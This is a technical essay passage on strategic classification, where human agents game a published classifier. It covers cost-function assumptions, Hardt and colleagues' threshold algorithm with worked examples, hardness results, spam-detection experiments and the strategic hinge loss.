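No cost function defined on more than one point can be both valid and outcome-monotonic. For any two different lists of features, x and x', at most one has the higher likelihood, so at least one of the moves between them has zero cost under an outcome-monotonic cost function. Under a valid cost function, both moves have nonzero cost.

Moritz Hardt is an author of both papers, so the two definitions don't come from rival schools. Jagadeesan and colleagues explain that they broke with earlier work so that their model could also describe agents who make mistakes. They cite a field experiment in which people spent effort changing their features in the wrong direction. If the cost function made such changes free, the model would not account for that effort.

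The conflict often has no effect on the agents of the standard model. With one feature and a rule that accepts high values, a rational agent either stays put or moves up, so the cost of moving down doesn't affect its choice, whether that cost is zero or very large. Jagadeesan and colleagues could therefore adapt an argument by Milli and colleagues about stable classifiers to valid costs when there is a single feature.

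The assumption that worsening is free is not literally true. Bankruptcy is expensive, for example, but no loan applicant has a reason to try it. In one of Milli and colleagues' examples, an aid organization wants to accept people who are in need after a disaster. A person who recovers becomes less likely to qualify, so an outcome-monotonic cost makes recovery free. This is absurd as a claim about real disasters, but it does no harm in the model because agents there want only to be accepted.

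The question matters once there are several features, because an agent may then lower one as part of a plan to get accepted. This is why the college's applicants can get accepted at zero cost when the cost function is linear separable.

### Free in at least one direction

*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (Sundaram, Vullikanti, Xu and Yao) calls separability a "strong and somewhat unrealistic requirement". It shows that under separability, if staying put is free, then for any two lists of features x and z, an agent can move for free from x to z or from z to x.

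The proof takes a few lines. Since staying at x is free, c₂(x) ≤ c₁(x), and since staying at z is free, c₂(z) ≤ c₁(z). Adding the two inequalities and rearranging gives

[c₂(z) − c₁(x)] + [c₂(x) − c₁(z)] ≤ 0.

The first bracket is the price difference for going from x to z, and the second is the price difference for going back. They can't both be positive if their sum is zero or less, so at least one of the moves has a price difference of zero or less. Taking the maximum with zero makes the cost of that move zero.

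Sundaram and colleagues give the example of a high-school student who averages 80 in math and 95 in literature. It would surely take this student some effort to appear as someone with 95 in math and 80 in literature. A student who started with those marks would find it just as hard to go the other way, because different students are good at different things. If keeping the same marks has zero cost, no separable cost function can assign a positive cost to both changes.

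Outcome-monotonic costs have the same weakness, even those that aren't separable, such as the squared one. The student who is less likely to be qualified incurs a cost to look like the other, who can make the reverse change at no cost. If the two are equally likely to be qualified, each can look like the other at no cost.

Hardt and colleagues' definition guarantees that some destination has zero cost, but not that staying put does. This loophole allows a cost function under which both students incur a cost, but only if at least one of them also incurs a cost for keeping their current marks.

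Hardt and colleagues give a better reply when they introduce separable costs, which are meant for situations where each state has its own cost, "independently of how it was reached". Books fit this description. A family with 100 books has paid for 100 books, whichever ones it bought first, and it is reasonable that going from 100 books to 50 costs nothing.

Spam fits it too. A spammer wants a message to sell something or spread malware, and each wording has some value for that purpose if it gets through. Let g(x) be the revenue that wording x gives up compared with the most profitable message. (Hardt and colleagues describe g as the usefulness of the message, but their formula then needs a minus sign.) Removing the malware link makes the message much less profitable, so it has a high cost. Putting the link back has zero cost, as the theorem says, which is plausible because it makes the message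 more profitable.

The student's marks don't fit this assumption. One could perhaps assign a value to each pair of marks, such as the hours of study an average student would need to earn them. But a student who is good at literature can't take back those hours and spend them on math. The cost of changing marks therefore depends on which skills the student already has, and a single value for each pair leaves that out. The objection is correct about skills but doesn't apply to purchases, so a modeler has to decide which of the two the features resemble.

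Hardt and colleagues also study costs that are the smallest of several separable costs, as when an agent can choose among several shops. Any cost function on a finite set of feature lists can be written this way, including one that charges both students. The objection no longer applies, because a shop may charge some agents for staying put as long as each agent has another shop that doesn't. However, their general construction needs as many shops as the square of the number of feature lists.

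### Five cases compared

Five cases show how the conditions differ. The first is the Euclidean distance between two lists of features. In the second, a family buys books at a fixed price and can throw them away for free. The third is free worsening, as in the bankruptcy example. The fourth is the squared gain in likelihood. The fifth is a feature that is expensive to change in either direction, such as where a family lives, since moving costs money whether the new home is nearer to the school or further away.

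The cost of buying books is outcome-monotonic only if the number of books is the sole feature and children from homes with more books are always more likely to do well. If test marks are also a feature, a better mark would have to cost the same as the number of books that raises the likelihood equally, and the price of books doesn't ensure this. The Euclidean distance is an upward-only cost when there is one feature, but not when there are two. Under an upward-only cost, raising two marks one after the other costs the same as raising both at once, whereas the straight-line distance is shorter than the two steps together.

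A cost function can also fail most of these conditions and still be usable. Shrivastava and colleagues' per-feature cost is neither valid nor a distance cost, because raising a feature has a cost and lowering it does not. With two or more features, it is also neither separable nor outcome-monotonic, because raising one feature while lowering another has a positive cost, and so does the reverse change. Yet the college's applicants have the same best responses under this cost as under an upward-only cost that assigns the same costs to raising each feature. Their best responses are also the same under a per-feature cost that treats rises and falls equally, which is both valid and a distance cost. This is because the three costs differ only in how they treat lowering a feature, which these applicants never have a reason to do.

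| Case | Valid | Separable, with free staying | Outcome-monotonic | Distance | Upward-only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | Yes | No | No | Yes | Only with one feature |
| Buying books, with free disposal | No | Yes | Only if books are the sole feature and more books always mean a higher likelihood | No | Yes, for purchases |
| Free worsening (going bankrupt) | Forbidden | Allowed | Required | Only if an equally large improvement is free too | Agents can't lower features |
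| Squared gain in likelihood | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Feature expensive to change in either direction | Yes | No | No | Yes, if both directions cost the same | Covers rises only |

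## Separable costs: why one threshold is enough, and what is hard without them

Separable costs are a good model of buying something but a poor model of acquiring a skill. Hardt and colleagues accept this limitation because separability makes the decision-maker's problem easy. If the decision-maker knows the separable cost function, an efficient algorithm can learn a classifier that is nearly as accurate after gaming as the best classifier of any kind.

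The strategic maximum is the best possible accuracy after gaming. The decision-maker chooses a margin ε and a failure probability δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns a classifier whose accuracy is within ε of the strategic maximum. The theorem doesn't restrict how features are distributed among agents, or how an agent's features determine the true label. It requires labeled examples that show agents' original features, such as records from before anyone had a reason to game.

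### Only the cheapest accepted point matters

The proof starts by identifying who ends up accepted under a given classifier f. The reward γ is 2 in Hardt and colleagues' units.

1. An agent with features x gets in if some accepted point y costs less than γ to reach, which means max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)} < γ.
2. Zero is always less than γ, so the condition is just c₂(y) − c₁(x) < γ.
3. The agent can't change c₁(x), so its best hope is the accepted point with the lowest c₂. That point is the same for every agent. Call its value s.
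4. The agents who get in are therefore exactly those with c₁(x) > s − γ.

The classifier f affects this result only through s, the lowest c₂ among the points it accepts. We can replace f with a rule that accepts every point whose c₂ is at least s. This rule accepts every point that f accepts and none with c₂ below s, so the lowest c₂ among its accepted points is still s. The same agents are therefore accepted, and the accuracy is the same.

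For example, suppose a school admits only children whose family owns a particular $300 encyclopedia. Under a separable cost based on the price of books, a family whose books are worth $300 can swap them for the encyclopedia at no cost. The school therefore admits the same children as it would if it required families to own $300 worth of books of any kind.

When the cost is linear, meaning that changing a feature has a fixed cost per unit, the replacement rule is a linear threshold classifier that uses those per-unit costs as its weights. Other weights give the decision-maker no advantage, however well they predict the label, so the labeled examples help only to choose the threshold.

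### The algorithm

Hardt and colleagues' algorithm takes n labeled examples and a description of the cost function, and it searches for the best threshold as follows.

1. For each example xᵢ, compute c₁(xᵢ), the value assigned to the agent's starting point.
2. Find the highest value of c₂ between c₁(xᵢ) and c₁(xᵢ) + 2. This is the most demanding threshold that the agent could still afford to meet, and it becomes a candidate, sᵢ. If c₂ can take any value, sᵢ is simply c₁(xᵢ) + 2. If c₂ takes only certain values, as when families buy whole books, sᵢ may be lower. If there is no value in the range, sᵢ is infinite.
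3. Add one more candidate, an infinite threshold, which rejects everybody.
4. For each candidate s, predict that an agent will get in if c₁(x) is at least s − 2, and count how many examples this prediction puts on the wrong side of their true label.
5. Choose the candidate with the fewest errors and publish the rule "accept if c₂ is at least s".

Step 4 uses c₁ and s − 2 because the examples show where agents start, while the published rule in step 5 applies to where they finish. Trying n + 1 thresholds is enough because the error count changes only when the threshold crosses the highest one that some agent in the sample would move to meet. Comparing each candidate threshold with each example takes about n² steps, and sorting the examples first is faster.

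### Five applicants

Suppose five applicants have scores of 1.0, 2.0, 3.2, 4.0 and 5.5, and the last three are qualified. Raising a score costs one unit per point, lowering it is free, and acceptance is worth 2 units. Here c₁ and c₂ both equal the score.

A threshold of 3.2 separates the original scores perfectly. Once the decision-maker publishes it, though, the applicant at 2.0 pays 1.2 and gets in. The applicant at 1.0 would have to pay 2.2, so stays out. The algorithm instead considers these six candidates:

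| Candidate threshold | Original scores predicted to get in | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 and above | 2 |
| 4.0 | 2.0 and above | 1 |
| 5.2 | 3.2 and above | 0 |
| 6.0 | 4.0 and above | 1 |
| 7.5 | 5.5 only | 2 |
| Infinite | None | 3 |

The decision-maker publishes a threshold of 5.2. The applicant at 5.5 already meets it, and the applicant at 4.0 can reach it at a cost of 1.2. For the applicant at 3.2, moving costs exactly 2, the same as the benefit of acceptance, and the rule is free of errors only if that applicant moves. In Hardt and colleagues' model an indifferent agent does not move, but their proof avoids the problem by assuming that no move costs exactly 2. In practice the decision-maker could publish 5.1, which gives the applicant at 3.2 a net gain of 0.1.

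Any threshold above 4.0 and below 5.2 would classify all five applicants correctly. The algorithm picks the top of this range because each threshold it considers is the highest score that some applicant would find worth reaching. This choice burdens the qualified applicants, whose total cost is 3.2 at a threshold of 5.2 but only 1.0 at 4.1. The algorithm does not account for this difference because it compares thresholds only by their number of errors.

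None of the five applicants started with a score of 5.2, so the rule relies on qualified applicants gaming it. *Incentive-Aware PAC Learning* (Zhang and Conitzer, 2021) gives a smaller example. Half the population is unqualified, with features x₁, and half is qualified, with features x₂. Nobody has features x₃. Agents at x₁ can pass for x₂, and agents at x₂ can pass for x₃, but agents at x₁ can't pass for x₃. Ordinary training would produce a rule that accepts x₂ and rejects x₁. Everyone at x₁ would then present x₂ and be accepted, so half the decisions would be wrong. Accepting only x₃ gets every decision right, because only qualified agents can present it.

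With the five applicants, it would be a mistake to consider only rules that nobody has a reason to game. Each applicant would find it worthwhile to match the next score up if that meant acceptance, so a rule that accepts one original score must also accept the score below it, or the applicant with the lower score will game it. Applying this reasoning down and up the list leaves only the rules that accept all five or none. Accepting everyone is the better of the two, and it makes two errors.

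Economists often consider only rules under which people report truthfully because, under the revelation principle, this restriction loses nothing. Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer (2021) explain in *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* that the principle holds in this setting exactly when imitation is transitive, that is, when A can pass for C whenever A can pass for B and B can pass for C. The applicant at 1.0 can pass for 2.0, and the applicant at 2.0 can pass for 3.2, but the applicant at 1.0 can't pass for 3.2, because that would cost 2.2.

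### How many examples are enough

Because the algorithm picks the threshold that does best on a sample, it may pick one that was merely lucky. Hardt and colleagues' bound says how large the sample must be to make this unlikely. For a single target rule, meaning the rule that gives the true labels, it is enough that

2√(ln(n + 1)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/(8n)) ≤ ε/8.

The first term accounts for the number of thresholds compared, since with more candidates it is more likely that one does well on the sample by chance. The term still shrinks as the sample grows, because it depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidates. The second term accounts for the confidence the decision-maker requires, and it also grows only slowly as δ gets smaller.

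The formula requires about 400,000 examples to come within 10 percentage points of the strategic maximum with 95% probability, and about 1.75 million to come within 5 points. These numbers are sufficient for any population and any target rule, so a particular lender or school would usually need far fewer.

The number of features doesn't appear in the formula. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* later showed, similarly, that the strategic VC dimension, its measure of complexity, is at most 2 under any separable cost, even when agents value acceptance differently.

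The guarantee weakens if the decision-maker uses the same data repeatedly. Hardt and colleagues imagine a school board that uses the same records first to predict academic success and later, when told to, to recruit for the basketball team. Other schools use the records to predict other things. Each use has its own chance of an unlucky sample, and these chances add up. A stronger version of the theorem covers a whole class of target rules at once, so that one good sample works for all of them. This version's guarantee includes an extra term for the richness of the class, measured by how well its rules can match random labels.

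### Why hard target rules don't slow it down

For some classes of rules, a modest number of examples may be enough to determine the right rule, but finding it would take an impractical amount of computation. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm is efficient even when the target rule belongs to such a class. They call this surprising and explain that gaming smooths out the difficulty.

The algorithm does not need to learn the target rule, because under a separable cost, even a decision-maker who knew that rule exactly could do no better than to use the best threshold on c₂.

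This means that the strategic maximum can be low. Suppose that among the five applicants, those at 1.0, 3.2 and 5.5 are qualified and the other two are not. Without gaming, a rule that accepted only those three scores would make no errors. But the other two applicants can lower their scores to an accepted one for free, so everyone gets in and the rule makes two errors. Checking each threshold shows that no rule can do better. The algorithm would find a rule with three correct decisions out of five, which fully satisfies the theorem's guarantee.

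Zhang and Conitzer found a related effect without assuming separable costs. They observe that with only two outcomes, the costs matter only because they determine which agents would find it worthwhile to pass for which others. If imitation is transitive, the number of examples a learner needs has a bound that doesn't depend on the class of classifiers it chooses from. In ordinary learning, by contrast, a learner who considers every possible classifier may need an unlimited number of examples.

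Gaming can make learning easier or harder. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025) proves that a class that isn't learnable from any number of examples can become learnable when agents game, but finds that the complexity of a class generally stays the same or rises. *Strategic PAC Learnability via Geometric Definability* proves that a learnable class can also become unlearnable, even under very simple costs. Separable costs rule this out because they reduce every classifier to one number.

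### Several separable costs

Hardt and colleagues extend the algorithm to cost functions that are the minimum of k separable costs, as when each family buys from whichever of k shops charges the least for the whole purchase.

The replacement argument still works, with one threshold for each shop. The school values each family's books at each shop's prices and accepts those that meet every shop's threshold. A family gets in if it can afford to do this through at least one shop. (In one step of the published algorithm, an agent counts as accepted only if all k costs allow it, but the proof shows that one is enough.)

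The search now has to cover combinations of thresholds, one per shop. With n examples there are n + 1 candidates per shop, so with k shops the running time grows roughly as nᵏ. For 1,000 examples, there are about a million combinations with two shops and about a billion with three. The number of examples needed grows much more slowly, roughly in proportion to k. A decision-maker with five or six shops to consider would probably have enough data but not enough computing time.

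A similar problem arises when cost functions differ between groups and agents can't choose theirs. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* adapts the algorithm to G groups, each with its own separable cost, to find the classifier that minimizes the highest group error rate. One number per group is enough to describe what any classifier does. The running time is exponential in G, so the method is practical only for a few groups.

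Reproducing an arbitrary cost function exactly can take a huge number of separable costs, so Hardt and colleagues offer an approximation that needs fewer when the cost is a distance. They choose landmarks so that every point is within a distance r of one, and set the cost of a move to the length of the route through the landmark nearest its start and then the one nearest its destination. By the triangle inequality, the detour adds at most 4r. The approximation uses one separable cost for each ordered pair of landmarks.

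Even this can be far too many. For scores between 0 and 10, 20 landmarks half a point apart put every score within 0.25 of a landmark. The approximate cost can then be too high by as much as 1, half the reward, and k is already 400. Hardt and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can avoid exponential growth in k, but they leave the question open.

### Why metric costs are hard

A metric is a cost that is zero only for staying put, is the same in both directions, and never makes a detour cheaper than going directly. Hardt and colleagues prove that for a certain class of metrics, no efficient algorithm can always get within 1/N^η of the strategic maximum, where N is the population size and η is any fixed positive number. The result assumes that P ≠ NP, meaning that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check.

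If η is ½, the theorem concerns an error of one percentage point for a population of 10,000 and a tenth of a point for a million. Because this error shrinks as the population grows, the theorem doesn't rule out an efficient algorithm that always gets within, say, 1%. It also relies on specially built metrics, so it doesn't show that the problem is hard with ordinary Euclidean distance. But it applies even if the decision-maker knows every agent's features and true label, so more data would not help.

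The proof turns 3SAT, an NP-hard logic problem, into a classification problem. A 3SAT formula is a list of clauses, each containing three literals, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether one can choose a literal from every clause without choosing both a variable and its negation.

Hardt and colleagues build a population with four kinds of points:

- for each literal in each clause, a group of unqualified agents;
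- for each pair of clauses, a group of qualified agents;
- for each two literals from different clauses that don't contradict each other, a meeting point with almost nobody at it;
- one point with an enormous crowd of unqualified agents.

Every move costs either 1.5 or 2.5, and acceptance is worth 2, so agents make only the moves that cost 1.5. Two moves cost at least 3, so no detour is cheaper than a direct move. The agents for a pair of clauses can reach the meeting points for literals from those clauses. The agents for a literal can reach the meeting points that involve it. The crowd can reach the original features of all the qualified agents.

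The decision-maker wants to accept the qualified agents, but accepting their original features would also admit the crowd. Accepting a meeting point instead would admit the qualified agents, but also the agents for that point's two literals.

Suppose there are three clauses, and therefore three qualified groups. Hardt and colleagues set the sizes so that each qualified group counts for 2 and each literal's group for 1⅔. If one literal from each clause can be chosen without contradiction, the three meeting points between them let in all the qualified groups, worth 6, and three unqualified groups, which cost 5. The decision-maker gains 1 compared with rejecting everyone. If no such choice exists, letting in all the qualified groups takes at least a fourth literal, and the cost rises to 6⅔. Letting in only two qualified groups gains 4 and costs at least 5. Rejecting everyone is then the best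 policy. (A formula with three clauses on distinct variables always has a solution, but the same reasoning works for longer ones.)

A decision-maker who could tell whether any rule beats rejecting everyone could therefore solve 3SAT. The gain from a satisfying assignment is only about 1/m² of the total, where m is the number of clauses, so the theorem rules out only very precise approximations.

Zhang, Cheng and Conitzer prove a similar result without distances. Finding the best rule is NP-hard when imitation isn't transitive, even with two outcomes and agents who all want the same one. When imitation is transitive, they can find the best rule efficiently by solving a minimum-cut problem, which means splitting a network in two by cutting links with the smallest total capacity. One side holds the accepted agents and the other the rejected ones. Each wrong decision adds to the capacity of the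 cut, and links of infinite capacity prevent the rule from rejecting an agent who could imitate an accepted one.

In the five-applicant example, imitation is not transitive, but the problem is still not hard. Under a separable cost, an agent with a higher c₁ can reach every destination that an agent with a lower c₁ can, so the agents form a single order and the decision-maker only has to choose a threshold. Under a metric cost, two agents may each be able to reach destinations that the other can't. In the 3SAT construction, this forces the decision-maker to consider combinations of meeting points.

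A common way around an NP-hard problem is to start with some rule and keep making small improvements. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) considered a decision-maker who changes the decision for one list of features at a time and stops when no single change helps. They proved that even finding such a stopping point is PLS-hard under metric costs, which means it is at least as hard as a large family of local search problems for which nobody knows an efficient method. Local search may still stop quickly on real data, but there is no general guarantee that it will.

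Their proof encodes the problem of dividing a network's nodes into two groups so that moving any single node would not increase the total weight of the links between the groups. It also gives a second proof that finding the best classifier overall is NP-hard. How hard it is to find a stable classifier, one that retraining would leave unchanged, remains an open question for the standard model. Anagnostides and colleagues proved it hard only in a version where the decision-maker also influences the agents' costs, for example through audits and penalties.

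### The spam experiment

Hardt and colleagues tested their algorithm on 7,076 short reviews, called tips, from Apontador, a Brazilian social network for recommending places. Half of the tips were spam. The researchers used the 15 of 60 available features that earlier work had found most useful for detecting spam, and rescaled each to a standard deviation of 1.

Hardt and colleagues set the costs by hand, based on the revenue a spammer would lose. Seven features, including the numbers of web addresses and phone numbers, were costly to decrease and got a coefficient of −1. Four others, including the number of followers, were costly to increase and got a coefficient of 1. The last four, such as the number of words, were cheap to increase and got 0.1. They describe these values as "rather arbitrary".

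Hardt and colleagues compared their algorithm with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard method that fits a linear threshold classifier to labeled data and does not account for gaming. If the assumed costs had been exactly right, the SVM would have done very badly, because a linear separable cost lets agents trade one feature for another at no cost. Hardt and colleagues considered that comparison unfair, so they deliberately gave their algorithm the wrong costs.

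The spammer's true cost in the tests was a mixture of the linear cost and the squared Euclidean distance. The algorithm was given only the linear part, with random errors in its coefficients. In one set of tests, these errors turned the coefficient vector about 23 degrees away from its true direction. The researchers then computed how spammers would respond under the true cost, and varied the amount of gaming, measured by how far a spammer would move in the direction of the true coefficients.

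The squared part of the cost penalizes sideways moves, but spammers can still make large ones. If it makes up 20% of the true cost and the amount of gaming is 1, a spammer will move 1 standard deviation in the direction of the coefficients but about 2.2 at right angles to it. An SVM whose weights point in a different direction is exposed to these longer moves.

The algorithm was more accurate than the SVM even with a small amount of gaming and substantial errors in the assumed costs. This supports the idea that a roughly correct cost function can be better than none. It is weaker evidence about real spam, because the gaming was simulated and the same researchers chose both the true costs and the errors. The SVM was also a weak baseline, since it was not designed to resist gaming.

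Since the weights came from the hand-set costs, the labels on the tips could influence only the threshold. This wastes information when there is little gaming, so Hardt and colleagues also tried a hybrid. They mixed the SVM's weights with the assumed cost coefficients, giving the SVM a share of 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, and ran the algorithm on the result. At 100%, the classifier differs from the SVM only in its threshold, so comparing the two isolates the effect of moving the threshold. The mixtures were often more accurate than either the algorithm's original classifier or the SVM across a wide range of gaming levels.

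## Distance costs: learning a linear classifier that allows for gaming

Under a linear separable cost, the cost of changing each feature determines the weights of the best rule, so the decision-maker can choose only the threshold. Under a distance cost, which depends only on the size of the change, the decision-maker can instead weight the features by how well they predict the label, as if nobody gamed, and then raise the threshold to allow for gaming.

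### Raising the threshold by the reach

When agents share a distance cost and a reward, a linear rule with weights w gives them all the same reach R, the largest rise in score they will pay for. If the decision-maker publishes a threshold t, the agents who get in are therefore exactly those whose original features x satisfy

w·x ≥ t − R.

To accept everyone who started with at least b points and nobody else, the decision-maker publishes b + R.

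The college gives 0.6 points per coursework mark and 0.8 per exam mark, and at a Euclidean cost of 0.5 per unit its applicants have a reach of 2 points. To admit only applicants who start with 10 points or more, it should publish a threshold of 12. An applicant who starts with 10 can gain the 2 extra points at a cost of 1, which is exactly what a place is worth. An applicant who starts with 9.9 would need 2.1 extra points at a cost of 1.05, so doesn't try. Applicant A, who started with 8.8 points and got in when the published threshold was 10, is no longer admitted.

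Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that raising the threshold of any linear rule in this way gives every agent, after gaming, the decision that the original rule would have given without gaming. If the most accurate linear rule for the original data gets 15% of agents wrong, the raised version gets the same 15% wrong. No other linear rule can do better, because gaming makes each one act like a linear rule with a lower threshold on the original features.

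This is why Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld write that knowing the cost function takes the "sting" out of Goodhart's law. They mean that gaming no longer reduces accuracy. Applicants who started with between 10 and 12 points still incur the cost of gaming.

### When a higher threshold is not enough

The result depends on everyone having the same reach. Suppose half of the college's applicants value a place at 1 and the other half at 1.5, which gives them reaches of 2 and 3 points. A threshold of 12 then admits the keener applicants from 9 points up, while a threshold of 13 admits the others only if they started with at least 11. No single threshold restores the original decisions. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that their proof requires only the largest rise in score that each agent can manage. But if this differs between agents, the decision-maker needs a separate threshold for each reach and a way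 to tell which reach each agent has.

Agents must also be free to move in the direction that raises their score at the lowest cost. Suppose marks can't go above 10. An applicant with 6 for coursework and 8 for the exam starts on 10 points and can reach 12 by moving to 7.2 and 9.6, at a cost of 1. An applicant with 10 and 5 also starts on 10 points, but can raise only the exam mark. Reaching 12 then takes 2.5 more exam marks, at a cost of 1.25, so this applicant doesn't make the change.

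The cost also has to keep rising with distance until it exceeds the reward. With a flat resubmission fee of 0.5, for example, everyone could meet any threshold for less than the reward.

Finally, the rule has to be linear. If agents will move up to 2 units, a rule that accepts everyone inside a circle of radius 3 ends up accepting everyone inside a circle of radius 5. A decision-maker who wants a circle of radius 5 can therefore publish one of radius 3, but no rule produces a circle of radius 1 after gaming, because accepting even a single point lets in everyone within 2 units of it. *Strategic Classification with Non-Linear Classifiers* proves a general version of this limit, in which the boundary after gaming can't bend around the accepted agents more tightly than a circle whose radius is the furthest an agent will move. Neural networks can approximate practically any boundary on ordinary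 data, but they lose this ability once agents respond.

### Why it is hard to train on agents' responses

When all the conditions hold, the decision-maker can train a linear classifier on the original data in the usual way and add R to its threshold. Otherwise, the decision-maker may have to train on the features that agents would present in response to the classifier.

Training usually changes a classifier's weights in small steps, each in the direction that lowers the loss, a number that is higher when the decisions are worse. This direction comes from the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. But a gradient can't describe a jump, and agents' responses jump, as applicant B's does when the threshold rises above 9.8.

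The usual loss functions cause a further problem. Let y be 1 for a qualified agent and −1 for an unqualified one. The hinge loss, which an SVM minimizes together with a penalty on large weights, is

max{0, 1 − y(w·x − b)}.

The hinge loss is zero if the agent's score is on the correct side of the threshold by at least one point, and it rises by one for every point the score falls short of that. As *Ambiguous Strategic Classification* (2026) explains, when the loss is computed on the features that agents present, anyone who moves lands exactly on the boundary and so has a loss of 1. A qualified applicant who games their way in therefore has the same loss as an unqualified one, although accepting the first is correct and accepting the second is a mistake. The loss also doesn't depend on where the applicant started, so it doesn't indicate how much higher the threshold would have to be to keep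 them out.

### Smoothing the response

*Strategic Classification Made Practical* deals with the jump by making acceptance gradual. If z is the score minus the threshold, the simulated agent's gain is

σ(z) = ½√((z/τ + 1)² + 1) − ½√((z/τ − 1)² + 1)

instead of −1 for rejection and 1 for acceptance. This function rises smoothly from −1 to 1, and a smaller τ makes the rise steeper. Training then repeats four steps:

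1. For each example, find the features that maximize σ minus the cost. The function σ is the sum of a convex part, which curves upwards, and a concave part, which curves downwards. The convex part makes the maximum hard to find, so the algorithm replaces it with a straight line that touches it at the current guess, solves the easier problem, and repeats from the new answer. Most attempts settle within five rounds.
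2. Compute the loss on these features.
3. Compute the gradient with a solver that also works out how the agents' features would change if the weights changed.
4. Adjust the weights.

The simulated agents only approximate those of the standard model. Since σ never becomes completely flat, an agent who has already passed still gains a little by moving further. Levanon and Rosenfeld used a gentle slope for training (τ = 1) and a steeper one for testing (τ = 0.2).

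More recently, Geary and colleagues trained classifiers with the total gradient, which counts both the direct effect of the weights on the score and their effect on the features agents present. In tests on linear models and one kind of neural network, these classifiers were consistently more accurate after gaming than those trained with other methods.

### The 2021 experiments

Levanon and Rosenfeld began with the spam data and the mixed linear and squared cost that Hardt and colleagues had used. They trained every classifier on the original data and tested it on simulated responses, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

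An ordinary linear classifier was right 81% of the time without gaming, but only about 54% of the time with it. Hardt and colleagues' algorithm reached about 69% accuracy when the squared part of the cost was close to zero, but soon fell to 50% as that part grew. *Strategic Classification Made Practical* reports about 80% for its own method once the squared part made up at least a fifth of the cost. The comparison was uneven, because the new method was given the true cost, while the older algorithm can use only separable costs and was therefore run with the wrong one.

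Levanon and Rosenfeld then used a squared distance cost on data about credit card defaults, card fraud and firms in financial distress, and halved or doubled the cost of changes. In every case, their method came close to the accuracy reached when no one gamed the classifier. They also trained a neural network on the histories of 422 firms, where a firm could alter only its latest figures. This network was roughly 15 percentage points more accurate than one that ignored gaming.

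None of these tests included the simplest remedy, an ordinary classifier with its threshold raised by the reach. The argument for raising the threshold also holds for the mixed cost in the spam test. That cost isn't a distance cost, but it depends only on the change in features, so every agent has the same reach. If agents responded exactly as in the standard model, raising the threshold would have kept the full 81%. The experiments show that ignoring gaming can greatly reduce performance, but in this basic setting they don't show that the decision-maker needs to train on responses.

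Another of their experiments provides a better reason for doing so. The agents had two features and could move only along a curve, so they couldn't take the shortest route to the boundary. A classifier trained as if they could move freely was 52% accurate, compared with 89% for one trained without accounting for gaming. When Levanon and Rosenfeld estimated the curve from the data and restricted the simulated responses to it, accuracy rose to 98%.

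### The strategic hinge loss

In 2022 Levanon and Rosenfeld found a way to avoid simulating responses at all. They keep the agent's original features in the loss function and measure how far these are from the point at which the decision after gaming would change. With a Euclidean cost of 1 per unit and a gain of 2 from acceptance, this point is 2 units below the published boundary, so they replace the hinge loss with the strategic hinge loss,

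max{0, 1 − y(w·x − b + 2‖w‖)}.

Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld extend this to every distance cost by replacing 2‖w‖ with the general formula for the reach, R = u*‖w‖*, which gives

max{0, 1 − y(w·x − b + R)}.

Suppose the college publishes a threshold of 12 and two applicants start with 10.5 points, one qualified and one unqualified. Both move to 12 and get in. The ordinary hinge loss on their presented features is 1 for each. The strategic hinge loss is 0.5 for the qualified applicant and 1.5 for the unqualified one, because both started half a point above 10, the lowest starting score from which an applicant can get in.

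Levanon and Rosenfeld compared the two losses on artificial data. On an easy problem, both gave nearly the best possible accuracy with all the training data, but the strategic hinge needed fewer examples. On a harder problem, the ordinary hinge with presented features never reached the best accuracy. It did poorly even on the training data, so the cause was a failure to find good weights, not overfitting.

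Unlike the ordinary hinge loss, the strategic hinge is not convex in the weights and threshold, because the reach depends on the weights and enters the loss for qualified agents with a minus sign. When a loss is convex, if no small change lowers it, no large change will either. The strategic hinge lacks this guarantee, so training can stop at weights that are better than nearby ones but far from the best.

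Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld restore convexity by adding a penalty of λR to the average loss, where λ is at least the proportion of agents who are qualified. To see why this works, add R to a qualified agent's loss. The result is

max{R, 1 − (w·x − b)},

and the larger of two convex functions is always convex. The more usual penalty on the length of the weights can also do this, but it may have to be enormous if some feature costs very little to change. Either penalty changes the problem, so the solution may be somewhat less accurate than the best rule.

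With a single known cost, the decision-maker can avoid the difficulty without any penalty. Let t = b − R be the threshold that applies to original features. The strategic hinge then becomes max{0, 1 − y(w·x − t)}, which is the ordinary hinge loss on the original data and is convex in w and t. If the decision-maker can choose any threshold, minimizing the strategic hinge therefore gives the same classifier as training an ordinary SVM and raising its threshold by R.

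Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld warn that minimizing a stand-in such as the hinge loss on the original data and then raising the threshold may not produce a good strategic classifier, and they cite this as their reason for using a strategic hinge. For a single known cost, the warning seems too strong, because their proof shows that raising the threshold preserves the ordinary classifier's accuracy. The strategic hinge is more useful when the decision-maker must allow for several possible costs, because each cost gives a different reach and no single threshold change can account for them all.

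### How many examples a linear classifier needs

The number of examples a learner needs depends on how flexible its class of rules is. A standard measure of flexibility is the VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension, the largest number of agents that the rules can sort into accepted and rejected in every possible way. With two features, linear rules can sort three agents in every way if the agents don't lie on a line, but they can't do this for any set of four, so their VC dimension is 3. With d features it is d + 1. A single number of examples is enough for every population if and only if the VC dimension of the class is finite.

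*PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* defines the strategic VC dimension in the same way, except that it counts the decisions after agents have responded. To get within ε of the best error rate in the class with probability 1 − δ, a learner needs a number of examples proportional to

(D + log(1/δ)) / ε²,

where D is the strategic VC dimension.

Under a separable cost, D is at most 1 if all agents have the same reward, because any rule then acts as a threshold on a single value and can't accept an agent with a lower value without also accepting those with higher values. The limit rises to 2 when some agents would rather be rejected, like workers without paid leave who preferred not to be selected for testing during the Covid-19 pandemic. There are then two thresholds, because agents who want acceptance look for the accepted point that is easiest to reach, and agents who want rejection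 look for the easiest rejected point. The limit doesn't hold if some agents have no preference, since they never move and the rule can classify them as flexibly as if there were no gaming.

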